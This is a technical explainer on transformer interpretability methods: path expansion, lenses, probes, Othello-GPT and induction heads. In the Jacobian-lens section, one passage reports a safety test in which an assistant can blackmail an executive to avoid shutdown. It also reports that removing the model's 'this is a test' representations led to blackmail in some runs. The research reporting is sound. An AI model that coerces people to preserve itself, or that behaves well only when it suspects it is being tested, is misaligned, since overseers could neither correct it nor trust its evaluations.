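On the prompt "Lima of", the head at "of" has a score of 2 for "Lima" and 0 for "of", which the softmax turns into weights of 88 and 12 percent. The head adds 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 to the logit of "Peru" and subtracts the same amount from that of "of". The embedding of "of" also reaches the unembedding directly, where it adds 1 to "Peru" and subtracts 1 from "of". The final logits are 0 for "Lima", −3.64 for "of" and 3.64 for "Peru", so the model predicts "Peru" with 97 percent probability, compared with 67 percent without the head. The stream at "of" ends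 up as (0, 3.64), and this vector alone does not show that 1 came from the embedding and 2.64 from the head.

### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers would multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding, so its logits would come from the table UE. At best, they would approximate the log-probability of each next token given the current one. These are *bigram* statistics, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

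Adding one layer of 12 heads changes the stream before the unembedding acts on it. Because U is linear, it acts separately on each term of the sum:

logits at i = UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(UOVE) tⱼ.

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, a column vector with a one in the token's vocabulary entry and zeros elsewhere, and h runs over the heads, each with its own a, O and V. Elhage and colleagues call this *path expansion*. It turns a product of layers into a sum of 13 paths from tokens to logits. The first is the *direct path*, which can affect only bigram statistics. Each of the other 12 passes through one head.

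Each head's path links a source token, a destination token and a predicted token. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a *skip-trigram*, and the one in the example is "Lima … of Peru". In their trained one-layer model, most heads used a large part of their capacity for copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's logit. The tokenizer treats "Ralph" as one token after a space, but splits it into "R" and "alph" without one, as at the start of a paragraph. Some heads copy the name despite this split by attending from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raising the logit of "alph".

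Elhage and colleagues measured copying with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. An eigenvector here is a weighted combination of tokens that the circuit maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attention to these tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has, on average, as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads had clearly more positive ones. This is good evidence of copying on average, and agrees with what the researchers saw when they read the token-to-token tables. But it does not prove that a head copies every token, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some attended tokens. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also bases a spectral analysis on these tables.

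The tables also show a kind of mistake. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in each case, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". As the forum post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains, the OV circuit receives only the source token, so one head cannot distinguish between skip-trigrams that share it. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models but did not measure how much these errors increased the loss.

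With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's OV table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a large database, where it is clear how a query works but there is far too much content to keep in mind. Single entries can also mislead, since a weight may be zero because another head already performs the same function. QK scores cannot be compared between destination tokens because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 2, 0 and −2 produce the same attention as 12, 10 and 8.

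### Two layers and 169 paths

In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, the second layer reads a stream that already contains the first layer's output. At each layer, a path can stay in the stream or pass through one head. That gives 13 × 13 = 169 paths to the logits: one direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer.

On each of these 144 paths, the first head moves information from one position to another and the second head moves it on to a third. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a *virtual attention head*. Its OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns. For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

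An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. The forum post *Formalizing Composition* defines them by whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, keys or values. *V-composition* changes the values, and therefore what the later head moves, and it produces virtual heads. *Q-composition* changes the query at the destination and *K-composition* changes the key at the source, and both change where the later head attends.

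One can derive Q- and K-composition by expanding the score of the later head. Let wᵢ be what one earlier head wrote at position i and bᵢ the rest of the stream there, and let S = QᵀK for the later head. Its score is then

(bᵢ + wᵢ)ᵀS(bⱼ + wⱼ) = bᵢᵀSbⱼ + bᵢᵀSwⱼ + wᵢᵀSbⱼ + wᵢᵀSwⱼ.

The first term does not involve the earlier head. The second is K-composition, the third is Q-composition, and the fourth involves both. With 12 earlier heads, the stream at each position has 13 parts, so each attention score in a second-layer head also has 169 terms. The count of 169 paths to the logits excludes these terms because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

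If a first-layer head writes the previous token's identity at each position, K-composition allows a second-layer head to attend to positions based on the token before each one. In the toy models, this produced *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

Elhage and colleagues measured composition from the weights. For K-composition, they used

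‖S·O₁V₁‖ / (‖S‖ ‖O₁V₁‖),

where O₁V₁ is the OV matrix of the first-layer head and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads strongly from the directions to which the earlier head writes strongly. In their two-layer model, they initially found K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads, and no significant Q- or V-composition. They later discovered that their software had computed a different quantity. The corrected diagram showed more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The K-composition they had originally reported remained.

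"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used an ablation to check that V-composition was weak, because the small effects of 144 virtual heads could still add up to a large one. The researchers first ran the model and recorded all attention patterns. They then ran it again with these patterns fixed, saving each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, and recorded the loss from the direct path alone. In a third run, they kept the patterns fixed and added the saved outputs to the stream in place of the new ones. Since the heads had computed the saved outputs from the embeddings alone, this run included only the direct path and the 24 single-head paths. The complete model's loss was only slightly lower, so the 144 virtual heads together contributed little. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the ablation did not measure the effect of Q- and K-composition.

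Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads would matter more in larger models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed composition scores for all eligible pairs of heads in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. If the directions of two heads were random relative to each other, the squared score would average exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs were significantly above this level for K-composition and 34 percent were below it. For V-composition, 25 percent were above and 65 percent below, and more pairs were below chance than above it in every model. This is inconclusive evidence against the speculation, since a quarter of the pairs is still many virtual heads. Wang cautions that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic".

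The result also depends on the score. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score even if the rest of the two subspaces barely overlap. Their measure ignores strength and sums the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces. In a two-layer attention-only model, it was high for both pairs that linked a previous-token head to the strongest induction head, while the composition score was high for only one. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two measures was at least 0.84 over all pairs, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 percent of either, so they give quite different lists of the strongest connections. Wang deliberately keeps the strengths because they show how much a head amplifies each direction.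 Both views are reasonable, and the weights alone do not show which connections the model uses.

### Limits of the expansion

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalization out of their equations. They could move most of it into neighbouring matrices, but the rescaling depends on the whole stream, and therefore on every path. Suppose one path contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 4), and the next layer divides the stream by its length, 5. The layer then receives 0.6 from the first path. Removing the second path reduces the length to 3, so the layer receives 1 from the first path, although that path has not changed. The rescaling thus gives the paths weights that vary with the input, and makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

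Attention patterns cause a similar problem. With fixed patterns, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, but the patterns depend on the text through a softmax. On the prompt "Lima Lima of", the head in the three-token example gives each copy of "Lima" 47 percent of its attention. Each copy then adds 1.40 to the logit of "Peru" instead of 2.64, even though the QK and OV tables are the same. Fixing the patterns shows what a head contributed given where it attended, but not why it attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

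The number of paths also grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has about 23 trillion (13¹²) paths to the logits, even without counting those through its MLPs. Researchers can group paths by the number of heads they pass through, as in the ablation of virtual heads, but there are too many to inspect individually.

The most serious omission is the MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness of their work. Path expansion requires the output for a sum of inputs to equal the sum of the outputs for each input, which is not generally true of nonlinear functions. If two paths contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron, it outputs 1, but the separate outputs, 3 and 0, add up to 3. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) calculates how two small changes to the input of the same component interact. The leading term is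 Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes and H contains the second derivatives of the measured output with respect to that input. When this term is not zero, one cannot score the importance of each path independently of the other.

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues expected that analyzing attention alone could explain less than the remaining third. Path expansion still works up to the input of a neuron in the first MLP, and shows how each token excites or inhibits that neuron, directly or through a head. It also works after the last MLP, whose neurons affect the logits linearly if one ignores normalization. Between those two points, researchers would have to interpret the neurons, as they had done in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this, except for neurons about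 5 percent of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

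## Reading the residual stream: lenses, attribution and probes

Where the MLPs block path expansion, researchers can still examine the residual stream directly. They take the vector at one position, partway through the model, and work out which words it makes more likely or which properties of the text it encodes. This shows less about how the vector arose, but it works at any depth and in large models.

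### The logit lens

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied a model's last steps (normalization, the unembedding matrix U and a softmax) to the vectors from earlier layers and called the method the *logit lens*. If xₖ is the stream after layer k, then

logit lens at layer k = softmax(U norm(xₖ)).

This is the prediction that the model would make if every layer after k added nothing.

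In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per position, the lens sometimes produced nonsense at the earliest layers. At later layers it produced words of the right type, and then better guesses. The model's final choice usually ranked high by the middle layers. After the words "model with 175", the lens showed "million" at intermediate depths and a comma at the end. The actual text continued with "billion".

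The lens can miss information that the model later uses. In one test, the prompt included the phrase "when people say plasma" and later ended with "Other times, when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The network must have kept a record of it somewhere in the meantime. At the first "plasma", the word remained unusually prominent in later layers, and nostalgebraist guessed that the model preserves rare words for copying. He could not explain why the rare pieces of "GPT" were not preserved in the same way.

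The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. A model could store "Peru" along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 20, and U would fit at most one of them. According to nostalgebraist, two things discourage such changes. A residual block leaves the stream unchanged unless it learns to change it, and training usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small updates over a few large ones.

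### The tuned lens

Some models represent the same feature in different directions at different layers. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed such problems to this *representational drift*. In one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's output made no sense before layer 21.

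Their *tuned lens* adds a learned matrix Aₖ and a learned constant vector bₖ for each layer:

tuned lens at layer k = softmax(U norm(Aₖxₖ + bₖ)).

Suppose an intermediate layer represents "Peru" along (1, 0), while the row of U for "Peru" is (0, 1). If we ignore normalization, the logit lens gives the stream (3, 0) a "Peru" logit of 0. A matrix that rotates the stream by 90 degrees turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the logit becomes 3.

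Belrose and colleagues trained the lens by adjusting Aₖ and bₖ to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They measured the mismatch with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They found the tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their causal experiments indicated that the tuned lens relied on features similar to those the model used.

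However, the tuned lens's training goal can lead it to hide intermediate steps. If the stream contains "Mars" and the model will later answer "red", the lens scores best by showing "red" immediately, even though "Mars" was the step that led to that answer.

### Direct logit attribution

The lenses show what prediction can be read from the stream at a given depth, but not which components contributed to it. *Direct logit attribution* measures each component's contribution, using the fact that the final vector is a sum. To compare two possible answers, it subtracts the row of U for one from the row for the other and takes the dot product of the result with each component's update.

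Let the stream have three dimensions, and let the rows be (1, 2, 0) for "Peru" and (1, 0, 1) for "Chile". Their difference is (0, 2, −1). If we leave out normalization, the logit difference splits like this:

| Component | Vector it adds | Share of the logit difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Attention head | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| MLP | (0, 1, −1) | 3 | 4 |

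The running total after each step is what the logit lens would give at that point. In a real model, the final normalization also rescales every share, and researchers usually hold that rescaling fixed.

The head directly contributes 2 of the final difference of 4, but removing it can lower the difference by more than 2 because the MLP reads the head's output. Suppose the MLP consists of one ReLU neuron that reads the stream with weights (1, 0, −1) and writes its activation times (0, 0.5, −0.5). The embedding alone gives this neuron an input of 1 − 1 = 0. The head's update adds 2, so all of the MLP's activation comes from the head. Without the head, the MLP writes nothing and the difference falls by 5, from 4 to −1. If the head had written (2, 0, 0) instead, its direct contribution would be zero, but removing it would still lower the difference by 3.

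Direct attribution can also overstate a component's importance. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete information from the stream. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model, where later heads removed much of what a first-layer head had written. Attribution gives the early head a large share and the later heads an opposing one, although the two mostly cancel. The shares are arithmetically exact, but they do not predict the effect of removing a component.

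### Probes and Othello-GPT

Lenses and attribution express everything in terms of output words, while a *linear probe* tests for a property the researcher chooses. It computes softmax(Wx + c), where each row of W is a direction for one possible value of the property, and learns W and c from labelled examples. The Bau Lab points out in its teaching material that probes need labels fixed in advance and that their results may not reflect how the model does its own task.

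Othello-GPT became the standard example of both problems. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The model never received the board or the rules, but nearly all of its top predictions were legal moves.

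The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. These probes did far worse on a network with random weights, so they were not just computing the board themselves. This suggested that the model represented the board, but not along simple directions.

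To test whether the model used this representation, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the nonlinear probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. On average, about 0.1 squares per position were wrong, compared with about 2.7 when they left the activations unchanged. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have memorized them.

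The poor linear result depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the discs of the player about to move. Linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly. These labels suit the model's task because the rules are the same for both players, so the model can apply one procedure on every turn.

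A short calculation shows why a linear probe failed on the original labels. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black if s and t are equal, and white otherwise. A linear probe computes a·s + b·t + c, which should be positive when (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and negative when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). But the two outputs in each pair add up to 2c, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of a, b and c works.

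Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predictions by pushing the stream along the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square. This simple addition worked about as well as the earlier edits through a nonlinear probe. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the model uses a linear representation of the board. They also show that a probe's failure can mean the researcher chose the wrong property. Trying another property is unusually easy in Othello because the full state of the board is known at every move. Ordinary text has no comparable set of known properties, which is one reason to use sparse autoencoders, since they need no labels.

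### Special axes, outliers and growing vectors

Trained models use some directions in the stream differently from others, although the architecture does not require it. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, a handful of coordinates held values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Setting these *outlier dimensions* to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000 percent, while removing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect.

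In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the direction of its steps depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step is roughly proportional to (1, 1). On the rotated axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same gradient is (2.6, −1.8), which gives a step of (1, −1). In the original coordinates that step is (1.4, 0.2), which points in a different direction from (1, 1).

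Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *From Attention to Activation*. They rotated the gradients before Adam scaled them and also modified the softmax in attention. The kurtosis of the activations fell from 1,657 to 3.1. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The drop supports the view that Adam causes the special axes, which are therefore probably a side effect of training rather than something the model needs.

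The stream's vectors also get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5 percent per layer in GPT-2 XL, or a factor of about 8 over 48 layers. If an early block adds an update of length 1 to a stream of length 10, the update is a tenth of the stream's length at first, but only an eightieth once the stream reaches length 80. Each later block normalizes what it reads, so the update's influence shrinks even though nothing has subtracted it. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that models drown out old information because this is easier than deleting it precisely.

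All of this complicates comparisons between layers. Two vectors can look similar only because they share the same outliers, and an edit of a given size is much larger relative to the residual stream at layer 5 than at layer 45.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a lens that relies on cause and effect instead of a trained predictor. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with a small change to the stream at layer k and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and affects the final stream at t and all later positions. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives that gives the size of each effect. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

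Jₖ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂xₖ(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is then softmax(U norm(Jₖxₖ)). The logit lens is the special case in which Jₖ leaves every vector unchanged.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the others, its average effect is 0. A direction that raises the logit by 1 in every context has an average effect of 1. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens therefore gives one direction that generally makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later.

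On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream. If these directions were the first two axes, the swap would turn the vector (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

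The swap might work only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". If so, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer. Instead, it took effect about 17 percent earlier. Neel Nanda, who worked on both the transformer framework and Othello-GPT and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, found this persuasive in a commentary that Anthropic invited. But when he repeated the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts. He reports that the core claims held up on that model, so the doubt concerns individual cases.

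### Which lens shows the intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts whose hidden step they knew in advance. The J-lens recovered that step most often on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, including the two-step factual questions, and the researchers still consider the logit lens very useful.

The tuned lens came last. On a question whose steps ran from "color" through "Mars" to "red", it showed "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the model. In earlier layers, its learned matrix barely changed the stream, and its advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word. How well a lens predicts the output is therefore a poor guide to whether it shows what the model is currently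 computing.

According to Nanda, much of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on later words. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" long before that word is likely to come next. The logit lens can easily miss this because it decodes a prediction of the next word, whereas a derivative over all later positions can detect it.

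### What the model does without these directions

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of vectors that can be built from a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they built probes for hidden concepts without using the J-lens and split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space later on.

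Other tasks hardly depended on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the stream. The model then named French as the language, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both kinds of task, so even a lens built from causal effects can show a concept that has no influence on the task.

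A broader ablation gave similar results. At each position, the team removed the ten most active J-lens directions over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

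The method was also applied to a safety test in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, it did so in 13, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. It still did not attempt blackmail in most runs, so suspicion of a test explains only part of its good behaviour.

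### Objections to the workspace claim

The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, which holds that information becomes conscious in humans when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether models have experiences. As evidence of wide availability, they replaced "France" with another country, such as China, in prompts about its capital, language and continent. The same swap could change all three answers. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Number words did worst, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that single-word directions do not match.

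The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, called the work a landmark. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they noted that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which the language model largely lacks. They also asked for proof of *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a content into the workspace. The Anthropic team then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the model's depth onwards they settled sharply on one country or the other. This answers part of the objection, but Dehaene and Naccache are still uncertain about the workspace's capacity limits.

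Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a more basic difficulty in the same collection. In the classic theory, the workspace connects separate modules, and no one has shown that a language model has any. Without them, it is unclear what it would mean to broadcast something to the whole system.

The case for a store of intermediate results does not depend on the analogy with the brain. Nanda accepts that such a store exists but declines to judge the analogy. He doubts some of the finer claims about the store's structure and expects the J-lens to produce many false positives. The J-lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", and Gurnee and colleagues found that it was much less accurate on these concepts. To fix this, they tried averaging activations over passages written to lead up to a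 given word. This method handled longer words well but sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the J-lens shows almost nothing intelligible, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether those layers lack intelligible concepts or the lens fails to read them. Even where the lens works, it gives an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without showing how the model relates them. The researchers also have not identified the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space.

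## Induction heads and measures of learning, 2022

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer model, which gave researchers a circuit whose formation they could follow during training. After the text "A B … A", the circuit raises the logit of "B", whatever the two tokens are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied when the circuit forms and how much it contributes to a model's use of earlier text in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

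### From "A B … A" to "B"

Suppose the text is "A B C A", the first three axes of the residual stream hold the current token's identity, and the next three are empty. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and writes the previous token's identity on the empty axes. The stream at B becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which means that the current token is B and the previous one is A. At C it becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which means that the current token is C and the previous one is B.

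The induction head is in a later layer. At the second A, its query is the current-token half of the stream, (1, 0, 0). Its key at each position is the previous-token half, multiplied by 5. The dot product is 5 at B and 0 at the other three positions, so B gets 98 percent of the attention. The OV circuit then copies the current-token half of the stream at B, which raises the logit of "B". This is an example of K-composition.

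A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this. At the final A, the head should attend to B in "A B C A" and to C in "A C B A", so its score for a token has to depend on the token before it. But a first-layer head computes each score only from the source token, the destination token and their positions, so its preference between B and C is the same in both texts, apart from any effect of position. A rule such as "attend two tokens back" would handle both texts but fail when the repetition comes at a different distance.

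Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method, which uses Q-composition, in GPT-2, a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the first A and copies its position to the second A. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to the token after the first A.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which had also been studying small transformers, reported a test of the circuit. His group replaced each head's attention scores with an idealized version and compared the resulting change in loss with the change from removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the difference. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65 percent, and also matching the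 last two tokens recovered another 10 percent. The simple description therefore accounts for nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on loss but only part of the induction head's.

### Scores for heads and for models

Olsson and colleagues could not identify induction heads from the weights in models with MLPs, so they defined the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no familiar phrases, so a head cannot rely on word pairs from its training data.

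To calculate the *prefix-matching score*, the researchers repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the head's attention from each token to the tokens that came directly after its earlier copies. For the *copying score*, they converted the head's output into logits, subtracted the mean and set negative values to zero. They then calculated the attended token's share of the total increase among the tokens in the sequence, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. An induction head both attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token and raises their logits.

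The *in-context learning score* is a whole model's average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra text. If the losses are 2.6 and 3.0 *nats* (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms), the score is −0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability.

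Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean only *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. Olsson and colleagues chose the broader measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the full-scale ones had up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. Before this *phase change*, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterward, it was about 0.4 nats lower.

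In the main account, the change happens between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while the technical details give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. In large models, the change comes perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. Ordinary one-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

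After the phase change, a model reading the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* was much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", which had occurred earlier in the text. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A mechanism that copies earlier continuations should produce both results.

The 0.4-nat gap then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training and hardly varied between models with two layers and models with 13 billion parameters. Larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, then improved by about the same amount as small ones. The mechanism may still differ, because gaining another 0.4 nats by the 500th token is probably harder for a model that already predicts the 50th token better, and may require more than induction.

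### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because they share a cause. For example, the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would allow many other mechanisms to form too.

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough for induction. In their *smeared-key* models, the key at position j became

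new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own number s between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains information about the A before it, without any help from an earlier head. With this change, a one-layer model went through the phase change, and a two-layer model did so earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement, but larger models could still use other mechanisms as well.

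The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers removed heads one at a time from the small models while holding the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Because the patterns were fixed, the ablations did not measure effects through K-composition, which is the main way a previous-token head contributes.

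Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs. But Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning in these models, because removing a head can disrupt neurons that depend on its output for other reasons. They had no ablations for the full-scale models. The match in timing is also weaker evidence for those models, because each had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, compared with 200 for each small model.

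In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also do more abstract matching. One had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. When given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. Another, with a score of 0.94, worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number stands for a combination of month or colour with animal or fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The researchers picked these heads as examples, so the results make it plausible that induction heads contribute to such tasks but do not show how much. They also suggested that other heads that rely on composition might form during the phase change and together contribute more in large models.

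### Three subcircuits behind a sudden change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small artificial task. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by another image of one of the two characters, and the model had to give the matching label. Its accuracy first levelled off at about 50 percent, when it was choosing between the two labels in the prompt, then rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

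A common progress measure for an induction head is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. This rose along with the phase change, but it does not show which part of the circuit had been holding up the rest. Singh and colleagues therefore used *clamping*: they fixed selected activations at the values that a finished circuit would produce, throughout training, so that the model had to learn only the remaining parts. They identified three subcircuits:

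- the first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward;
- the induction head matches its query to the right key;
- the induction head copies the label to the output.

A similar phase change occurred even when Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern, which researchers often use to track the formation of induction heads. The loss fell smoothly when they clamped everything except copying. It also fell more smoothly when they left only the query–key match to learn.

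A product of three numbers shows how gradual learning can look sudden. Suppose that a model outputs abc, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient for a has a magnitude of only about 0.01, because b and c are both small. If b and c were fixed at 1 and a were still 0.1, it would be 0.9. Each number therefore grows slowly while the others are small, and all three speed up as they grow. The experiments support this kind of interaction, but they do not establish that the subcircuits form in a fixed order.

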